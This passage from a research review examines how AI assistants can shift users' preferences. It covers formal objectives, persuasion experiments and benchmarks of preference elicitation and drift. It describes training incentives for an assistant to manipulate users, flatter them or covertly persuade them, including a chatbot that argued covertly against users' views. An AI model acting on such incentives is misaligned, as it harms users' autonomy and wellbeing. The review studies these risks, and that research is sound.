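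The result depends on how far ahead the algorithm plans. If the example lasted one evening, the current taste would favour documentaries. Over six evenings, it would favour gambling streams, which would earn 45 points compared with 43 for quiz shows. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a person with two possible reward functions who can be moved permanently from one to the other. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the move than without it, every policy that maximises current reward over a long enough period will influence the person.

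Looking only a short way ahead doesn't solve the problem, because a system that optimises for the next click will favour clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes users trust the recommender less later. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon discourages influence that backfires later, but it also gives the system time to benefit from influence that works slowly.

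Other training methods correspond to other columns. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people usually judge a language model's answer after reading it, so it has already affected them. Carroll and colleagues compare this to scoring by the final preference, and suggest that it can reward flattery or a false air of authority. If developers instead learn someone's reward function once and then train on it, they are scoring the model by the person's initial preference. A therapy chatbot trained this way might encourage unhealthy ways of thinking that the user endorsed at the start, even if the user would soon have begun to question them.

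These arguments concern the best policies in small, invented examples where the designer knows every reward function and how each action changes it. They show which behavior training rewards, but not how strongly real systems influence people.

### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an assistant whose actions can change preferences. The table applies each to the three evenings, assuming that without the assistant the person would have kept watching documentaries.

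| Objective | Which preference does the scoring | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one held at each step | Quiz shows | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The one held at the end | Gambling streams | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The one held at the start | Documentaries | Can lock in a preference the person would have outgrown |
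| Natural shifts reward | The ones the person would have had without the assistant | Documentaries | Gives up on helping people develop better preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The one held at each step, provided preferences develop as they would have without the assistant | Documentaries | May leave the assistant almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The one held now, looking one step ahead | Documentaries | Can favour clickbait and makes the assistant less capable |
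| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone has to decide what is correct |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each with a veto | Documentaries | Often allows only inaction |

An assistant scored by a person's initial preference can still have a reason to change that preference. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition motivates him to become one. He then hates the life, which scores -10 points per step under his new preferences, but the assistant keeps him at it because it is still scored by his old ambition. The natural shifts and privileged objectives can fail in the same way.

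ParetoUD, one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals, allows a policy only if every reward function the person could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. It then picks an allowed policy that no other allowed policy improves on for one reward function without being worse for another. In the example, the documentary lover vetoes everything but documentaries, and would veto the running club too. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes this test, so the rule would probably often select it. Carroll and colleagues accept that ParetoUD is conservative, and say that if no useful action passes, designers may need to ask whether to build the system at all.

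### How much AI conversations change people

The largest recent field experiment found that covert influence had very little effect (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). The 3,160 participants, all American voters, first spent four weeks getting used to a custom chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval that just reached zero. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point in the covert group and 21 points in the open one.

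The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade, since only 60% of the people assigned to it ever saw a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Even if the whole effect came from those people, it would average only about 0.06 standard deviations among them. But people who ask a shopping assistant for advice raise the relevant subject every time, so this result is less reassuring about shopping assistants than about political persuasion.

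The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation only immediately afterwards, so it may have faded. In an earlier test with the same participants, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations at first, and the difference had shrunk to 0.10 three weeks later.

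*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a more durable effect. In the study, 53 people rated the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale and discussed them with chatbots, which tried to change their ratings of half the acts. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, the average rating of acts that the chatbot had defended fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up. The average for the control acts went from 5.58 to 5.55 and then 5.38. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but ratings of the defended acts had fallen 0.47 points more than ratings of the control acts both times. The chatbot defended only acts that people had initially rated above the midpoint, so random error in those ratings could explain part of the decline, although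 the researchers report checks that ruled this out.

Other studies found that directed conversations can have lasting or wider effects, though not consistently. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026), 521 of 554 British participants answered a survey two weeks after the experiment. Role-play with a language model still had small positive effects on their support for refugees and related policies, but this analysis was exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) gave chatbots a moral outlook. People who talked to a chatbot that stressed duties and rules came to think more in those terms, which led to more negative attitudes to several policies. A chatbot that stressed consequences also moved people towards its outlook, but their policy attitudes did not change systematically.

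Conversations can influence people even when nobody designed them to persuade. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with a language model shifted people's opinions, though the model had not been told to persuade anyone. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 Americans to advise people facing dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where their partner doesn't want to live. Some participants first talked the problem through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything or advocate any value. The others read a fixed AI-written summary. Compared with the summary, the conversations moved people's values towards personal interests and away from social ones by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations.

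This difference was close to zero by the next dilemma in the same half-hour session. A temporary shift could still affect a decision someone makes straight after a conversation. But Rahman and colleagues did not score which side people's advice favoured, so the study doesn't show whether the shift changed what people recommended.

The clearest evidence about choices concerns the choice to talk to an AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

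The gap came mostly from the people who had talked to a human. Among those assigned to an AI, about 68% already preferred an AI before the conversation. Among those assigned to a human, the share who preferred an AI fell from about 62% before the conversation to 45.5% after it. The comparison is rough because the before and after questions differed, but it suggests that a short conversation with a human stranger changed more people's preferences than one with an AI.

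In another study by Shi and colleagues, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those told to discuss personal topics, and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those free to discuss anything. Among those given impersonal topics, it went from 20.2% to 19.0%. These are stated preferences at the end of the month, so they don't show whom people turned to or whether the change outlasted the study.

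Part of this change may be learning. In the five-minute experiments, people found the AI more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected, so they may have discovered that it offers something they would always have liked. But the month of personal conversations also lowered the share who would choose a human, from 82.6% to 72.3%. People can learn that AI is good company without thinking less of human company, so what some participants wanted may also have changed.

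There is less evidence about ordinary products. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* cites a randomised experiment in which persuasive conversation changed people's choices of sponsored products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) notes that early experiments on steering consumers used only simple two-way choices or constrained laboratory settings.

### Serving present preferences

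In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. On one view, the assistant should order it, because Alice is the one who will eat the burger, and holding her to an old instruction gives her earlier self authority over her present self.

An assistant can satisfy a person's present preferences by changing them. In Carroll and colleagues' continuation of the story, the assistant learns that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and perfectly happy with the assistant, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

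A defender can reply that this is an objection to how the assistant was trained. An assistant that was never rewarded for Alice's future satisfaction could still obey her current request, and it would have no reason to soothe her for later gain. But if Alice has no preference yet, the assistant still has to decide what to show her first, and that decision may determine what she asks for.

### Serving informed or later preferences

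Alice might want the burger only because she has misread a test result. An assistant that served her informed preferences would correct the mistake first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this approach could extend to what people would want after more reflection. A simpler version is to check whether people later endorse the outcome.

But the influence can itself produce the later endorsement, as with the gambler in the example, who scores the three evenings at 30 and has no complaints. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a child, teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. People don't know what parenthood is like until they have a child, and by then they judge it by values they gained from becoming a parent. An assistant therefore cannot get a neutral judgment by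 waiting until the person has had the experience.

One reply is to count only changes that come about in an acceptable way. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes this distinction for moral judgements that shift over time. The AI should follow a change that comes from thinking about all the information, and treat mere fluctuation as noise. To tell the two apart, the AI has to know why the judgement changed. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a partial check by comparing how people's views change after talking to a language model with how they change in deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue with balanced information. A match would suggest that the model moves opinion in much the same direction as public deliberation, but it would not show that any one person had good reasons to change their mind.

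Another reply is that people should decide by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). If only the initial and final selves count in the television example, documentaries win when the initial self has more than 60% of the weight, quiz shows win when it has between 20% and 60%, and gambling streams win when it has less than 20%.

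This turns a disagreement about which self counts into one about how much each self counts, which allows compromise. But an assistant can choose which future selves exist, so it can raise the average by creating one with strong, easily satisfied tastes. Someone could respond by giving less weight to future selves who have little in common with the present person. A moderate discount would rule out the gambling streams, but it would also rule out the running club, because the example gives both the same numbers.

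### Limiting the process of influence

Kanwal and Tran propose Constructive Alignment, which doesn't try to settle which preference is correct. The assistant aims to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five limits on how it changes the person. It should not put someone's short-term wants in conflict with their deeper values beyond some tolerance. The person should still endorse what happened when they look back. The assistant should not shift preferences too far or too fast, or worsen factual errors in the beliefs behind them. The less sure it is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

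They measure the shift in preferences at time t by comparing the assistant's policy π with a baseline policy π₀:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here d is a distance, and the expectations are the person's average preferences at that time under each policy. One limit applies to Δ at every step and another to its total.

This measure misses influence that could push a preference in either direction. Suppose someone's political preference is a number from −1 to 1 and would stay at 0 under the baseline. If the assistant is equally likely to push them to −1 or 1, their average preference is still 0, so Δ is zero even though they are certain to end up at an extreme. Measuring the average distance from the baseline, instead of the distance between averages, would fix this.

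Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it could be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline works for limiting manipulation but fails when someone's preferences are already on a harmful course, as in addiction. Under that baseline, an assistant that helped a gambler lose interest in gambling would use up its allowance for influence just as quickly as one that created the interest.

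The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it was acceptable. A limit of 0.1 standard deviations would have allowed Velez and colleagues' covert campaign and prohibited the open conversation, even though people there could see what the chatbot was arguing and answer back. The limit on factual errors might not stop the covert campaign either, because a one-sided argument can be entirely true.

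Kanwal and Tran can reply that they present the five limits as one possible set, and that designers could add a rule against hidden persuasion. They want designers to state their value judgements openly, and they think systems with more influence should meet stricter requirements. Their proposal still leaves most of the difficult judgements to whoever sets the limits.

### Norms for the assistant's role

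Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment because they come from people's values and reasons, which can also change. They propose aligning an assistant with standards for being a good assistant instead. Such an assistant would admit that it is unsure what the person wants and help them make an informed choice without claiming to know which option is best. It would sometimes put the person's values ahead of an immediate request, and it would let those values grow through exploration and reflection without manipulating them. It would also refuse to harm others.

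They argue that developers already do something like this. When annotators compare a chatbot's answers, they usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful each one is, rather than which one they would like to receive. These judgements are evidence about a standard, even though researchers call them preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider how to remove an assistant's incentive to manipulate its user. If an assistant earns a reward for following whatever the current instruction is and adds up its rewards across instructions, it gains by persuading the user to give easier ones. They suggest that the assistant should rank outcomes only when they occur under the same sequence of instructions, and treat outcomes under different sequences as incomparable. It would then have no reliable tendency to prefer one instruction over another. They say it is still unclear how to build this at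 scale.

The main objection to role norms is that they assume we already know which influence is acceptable, which is the question in dispute. An assistant needs to know this to support "acceptable" exploration and avoid manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues found it hard to specify. It also matters who writes the norms, since a company that profits from engagement might define acceptable influence too broadly.

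Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that everyone affected should negotiate the norms. People have also set norms for other roles without a theory of changing selves. A doctor may warn a patient about smoking but may not lie to frighten them, and a teacher may try to make a pupil enjoy poetry. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason, since people generally manage to help each other acceptably even when it is unclear what would help.

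Norms of this kind could allow an assistant to suggest the running club openly but forbid it to start someone on gambling streams. None of the eight objectives can distinguish these cases from the scores alone unless a designer decides in advance which preference is correct. The norms can because they include a judgement that running is usually good for people and gambling often is not. Anyone who wanted assistants to serve preferences so that designers could avoid such judgements will see this as a drawback.

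## How conversational assistants deal with users who are still forming preferences

To help someone make an informed choice, an assistant has to notice when they can't answer its questions. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time can give a size and a budget, but they won't know how deep the tread should be. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) use a similar example to argue that most assistants built on language models wrongly treat every user as an expert who only needs to be asked what they want.

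CoPref, a model of the user, sorts a product's features by what a person needs before they can have a preference. People can usually say what price they want to pay as soon as someone asks. They may need to see a few sweaters before they know which neckline they like, or an explanation before they can choose between viscose and lyocell. For the same feature, one person may need a question and another an explanation.

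Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and an explanation. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation.

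People could often answer after getting the help they wanted, but these figures don't show how much the help contributed, because the researchers did not ask anyone again without it. Any written answer counted as a preference, and nobody checked whether people still held it a week later. The figures may also be too low in one respect, because someone who looked at the examples and decided that the feature didn't matter to them counted as a failure, even though that would be useful information for an assistant. The sample was small, young and recruited by word of mouth.

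### Simulated shoppers

To test assistants, Saracay and colleagues built CoShop, a benchmark with 100 simulated shoppers each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper is based on a real person's history of purchases or ratings, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. The assistant gets up to five turns of conversation, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The simulated shopper picks one, using only the features it has formed preferences about by then. The pair succeed if the shopper picks the target.

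Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it received all of a shopper's preferences at the start, but 27.6% with shoppers who were still forming theirs. The table gives the results from June 2026.

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books | Average | Share of the shopper's preferences formed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% | 28% | 33% |
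| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% | 28% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% | 19% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% | 16% | 23% |

No model passed 56% in any category. GPT-4.1 mini, one of the weaker models, did best on average, apparently because it typically used all five turns and showed the most examples. GPT-5.2 stopped after two turns in 37% of conversations and spent more effort searching. All five models are older than GPT-6, so current assistants may do better.

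Part of the drop comes from starting with less information. To separate out this effect, the researchers also tested shoppers who began with the same gaps but could answer any question. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with them and 27.7% when shoppers needed examples or explanations for some features. The models' instructions summarised the theory about which features need what kind of help, but the typical conversation with every model contained no explanations. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said.

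The models showed examples but often described only the features the shopper had already mentioned. Replacing these descriptions with complete ones raised GPT-4.1 mini's average from 36% to 46%. This gain probably overstates the benefit of longer descriptions for people, because a simulated shopper forms a preference about a feature after a single suitable mention and never forgets it, while a person who reads a list of 77 facts about a sweater will skip most of them.

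### Preferences that change over months

An assistant that has learned what someone wants can still go wrong if their preferences change. Real conversations rarely record when or why a preference changed, so researchers can't easily tell whether an assistant has kept up. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) therefore first decided how each simulated user's preferences would change, then had language models write six months of conversations to match.

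One simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she tells the assistant that she likes to be comforted with stories and imagery. After several more life events, including a fire at the restaurant, the program changes her preference to step-by-step plans. She does not state the new preference in the conversations that cover such events, although she may hint at it in later ones. In December, nervous about a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost. The model being tested must choose among five replies, including a story, which suits her old preference, and a three-step plan, which suits her new one.

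The benchmark has 4,245 such questions about 360 users, and 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed. In results published in November 2026, the best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Models can score below chance because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without seeing the history, which removed questions where the right reply looked best on the surface. When the researchers loosened this rule to require wrong answers from at least three of the five, average accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often an assistant would fail in ordinary use.

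Every model did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was only 2.7 points. Models mostly struggled to work out any preference from such a long history. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the old one 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly. This small excess came mainly from histories written by OpenAI's o3, for which the figure was 38.2%. It was 25.7% for histories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for those by Gemini 3 Flash.

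Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, tended more strongly towards the old preference. Li, Paranjape and colleagues tested them on 200 questions about changed preferences and varied what the models could read.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full six months | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the conversations about the preference and the life event | 27.0% | 58.0% |
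| The same conversations, plus a sentence stating the new preference | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Notes the model had made from the conversations in the second row | 21.5% | 42.0% |

With the full history, the old preference accounted for 41% of GPT-6 Astra's errors and 53% of Gemini 4 Argon's. Stating the change helped both models, but removing the irrelevant conversations did not, so they had trouble inferring the change even from the relevant conversations alone. GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong when told the new preference explicitly.

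Giving Claude Opus 4.5 only ten turns, selected by searching the history for relevant passages, lowered its accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%. Such a search can miss the life event that changed a preference. For example, searching for what someone likes in a pep talk will not find the conversation where they mentioned a fire. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, fewer than the 22.1% expected from picking turns at random.

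### Interests that fade or expire

Many changes in preference have no dramatic cause. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for gradual changes in more than a million likes, views and skips on social media, arranged as 30-day histories of 200 users. Of 1,554 sustained interests, 77% kept recurring, 13% faded and 8% grew, while about 1% were brief bursts. On these figures, an assistant that assumed interests were fixed would be out of date on about one in five of them within a month.

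However, each history mixes activity from several people. To make the data anonymous, Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues (2026) grouped at least ten real people with the same interests, pooled and shuffled their activity, and drew a sample from the pool to create each user in *GISTBench*. An interest could seem to fade because one person's clicks were followed by another's. Grouping people by shared interests probably also makes those interests recur more steadily than they would for one person. The 77% is therefore weak evidence about how stable anyone's tastes are. A person may also skip a cooking video only because they are in a hurry.

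Jiang and colleagues used these histories to write longer simulated lives, with chatbot conversations and calendars, and tested assistants on them in August 2026. One test asks a question after a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise, has ended. GPT-5.5 did best when it had condensed the history into notes, scoring about 80% and relying on the expired interest about a quarter of the time. It was also tested with a commercial memory system that retrieves separate stored facts, which can still match a fact about cruises to a question about holidays after the cruise is over. With that system, it scored 57% and relied on the expired interest about half the time.

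Notes helped here but not in the HorizonBench test, perhaps because the tasks differ. To disregard a past cruise, an assistant only has to notice that it is over. The restaurant owner's assistant has to guess how a fire and its aftermath affected her taste in pep talks, which it can't do later if its notes leave out the fire.

### Deciding whether to ask, show, explain or wait

Asking more questions doesn't always help with these two problems. In *PREFDISCO*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on ten sets of problems, from mathematics to social situations. The simulated users had preferences about how the assistant should explain its answers, such as with little jargon or a lot of reassurance. In 29.0% of the combinations of model and problem set, answers fitted the user worse when the model tried to learn their preferences than when it gave a generic answer.

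The models had five turns but asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. But when the researchers forced models to ask a set number of questions, more questions improved the fit in social problems and worsened it in mathematics and science. Tailoring an answer also made it less accurate. Models solved 65.2% of the problems when they ignored the user, 61.8% when they received the user's preferences in advance, and 60.1% when they had to ask. These were 2025 models, and asking too little may no longer be the main problem. In CoShop, the typical conversation contained six to ten questions, but the shoppers couldn't answer many of them.

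How an assistant asks questions also matters. *IntentRL* (2026) instructs its clarifying assistant to ask one question at a time, about the most critical missing information, and to offer two or three possible answers. These options give an undecided user something to react to, but a user with no view may just pick one. The instructions also forbid repeating a question, so the assistant may not notice when a user's earlier answer has changed.

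Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have a robot ask only about what a person has failed to teach it. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may carefully avoid the laptop but forget to keep the mug away from people. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, assumes it knows nothing about the distance to people, and ignores irrelevant objects. It then shows two paths, A and B, that differ in how close they come to a person, and tells the user to compare them on that feature. It predicts the answer with the Boltzmann formula, but gives each feature its own β, so the exponent for a path x is

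$$\sum_l \beta_l w_l\,\phi_l(x)$$

where φ measures each feature of a path, w is how much the user values that feature, and β is how much attention they pay to it. If the user follows the instruction, β is zero for everything except the distance to people.

In simulation, choosing questions this way recovered the user's rewards up to 30.8% better than a standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, the choice of questions and the instruction each helped, and they worked better together.

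The method depends on users doing as the robot asks. Suppose path A is one unit further from people but half a unit closer to the laptop, and the user values distance from people at 0.5 a unit and distance from the laptop at 2. With β = 1, someone who thinks only about people will pick A 62% of the time, while someone who can't help thinking about the laptop too will pick A 38% of the time. The robot would then infer that this second user wants hot coffee closer to people. The method also assumes that users already know what they want and have just taught it badly, so the instruction could influence someone who is still deciding.

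An assistant can also decide what to do based on why it is uncertain. In *Vision*, a proposal without experiments, An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish uncertainty due to too little data from uncertainty due to real variation in what a person wants. Suppose one person has closed the blinds on one afternoon out of two, and another on 50 out of 100. The best estimate of how often they close them is 50% for both. But if the assistant starts with no idea of the rate, the plausible range is about 9% to 91% for the first person and 40% to 60% for the second. An and colleagues would have the assistant ask the first person about their habits. For the second, it might ask whether they are working at a screen, or stop trying to predict what they want and choose the action that is easiest to undo.

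Such an estimate also has to account for the order of the choices. If the second person left the blinds open for 50 days and then closed them for 50, they have probably changed their habit, and an assistant that only counts the choices will mistake the change for variation.

An assistant may be unsure whether someone would like working with the blinds closed, and a person who has never tried it may not know either. Suppose closing the blinds is worth 1 if the person would like it and −1 if not, with equal chances, leaving them open is worth 0, and each question subtracts 0.2 because it is annoying. If the person can answer, asking is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average. If there is only a 10% chance that they can answer, asking is worth −0.15. Closing the blinds for ten minutes might subtract 0.3 but give them a 90% chance of finding out, which makes it worth 0.15. The assistant therefore needs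 to estimate how likely the person is to know their own preference, as well as how unsure it is itself.

The assistant should also let people correct its conclusions about their preferences. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) objects that several methods refine an estimate of a user's preferences during a conversation but store it in a form the user can't easily inspect or adjust. Even a correct estimate may need changing later, because people's criteria can drift.

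Assistants should sometimes stay silent, and current ones are uneven at this. One of Jiang and colleagues' tests checks whether the assistant stays silent when it has no good reason to interrupt the user. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 89%, and GPT-5.5, reading the full history, scored 47%. Another test checks whether the assistant warns of a likely mistake, such as booking a train to Newark before a flight from JFK, and stays silent when nothing is wrong. No model scored above 12.5%. An assistant that rarely interrupts can do well on the first test but miss cases where the user would have wanted to hear from it.

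### How closely the simulated users match people

CoPref describes its simulated shoppers as constructing their preferences, but in the terms used earlier, they discover them. The target item fixes every preference in advance, and the conversation only determines which ones the shopper becomes aware of. Showing a shopper five red sweaters will never make it like red, so the benchmark can't penalise an assistant for steering people's preferences. *DiscoverLLM* (2026), which trains assistants with a similar kind of simulated user, acknowledges this limitation. Saracay and colleagues report that this training improved the satisfaction of real users. That is better evidence than a simulated score, although people can also be satisfied with a preference the assistant gave them.

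CoShop also departs from the study of 25 people by using a real customer's purchases to decide what each simulated shopper can answer. If 10% of the catalogue is striped but 40% of the customer's purchases are, the simulated shopper can say at once whether it wants stripes. If the customer bought stripes about as often as chance would predict, the simulated shopper needs examples, and if the customer bought them less often, it needs an explanation. By this rule, only 14% of the clothes shoppers can say what price they want when asked, and 26% need a technical explanation of price. But CoPref gives price as an example of something people can simply state, and the features that needed explaining in the human study were mostly details such as shoulder style. The benchmark probably makes clothes shoppers less able to answer questions than people are, which would exaggerate the drop in scores.

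PersonaMem-v3's users are built from real activity, but the order of events in their histories doesn't come from a real person. Fostiropoulos and colleagues compared these pooled users with 593 individuals and found that language models ranked similarly on both. That comparison supports using the data to test whether a model can identify someone's interests, but it provides no evidence about how those interests change.

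HorizonBench has the most human evidence about preference change. Li, Paranjape and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Every two weeks, participants named a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again two weeks later. For 17.5% of the 470 events analyzed, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. To match this, the researchers gave each simulated event a 15% chance of changing preferences. The match depends on the three-point threshold, since the human figure would be 46% with a threshold of two points and 7% with a threshold of four.

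The human data support how often and how much preferences change in the benchmark, but not the direction of the changes. For example, a language model generated the restaurant owner's eventual preference for plans over stories. Three readers saw the same kind of evidence for 60 questions, and their majority answer matched the program's 87% of the time. This shows that the changes are reasonable guesses, but not that people who go through such events change in that way. The participants were also unusual, since nearly all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. They rated things like spicy food and taking risks, while many of the benchmark's questions concern how an assistant should talk.

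Some of the measured change may be rating error, which the free-choice experiments also found, so some ratings would have moved over two weeks even if nothing had happened. The 17.5% excludes delayed and cancelled events, but the study includes ratings for those too. If preferences moved almost as much when the event never took place, the simulated users' preferences change too often.
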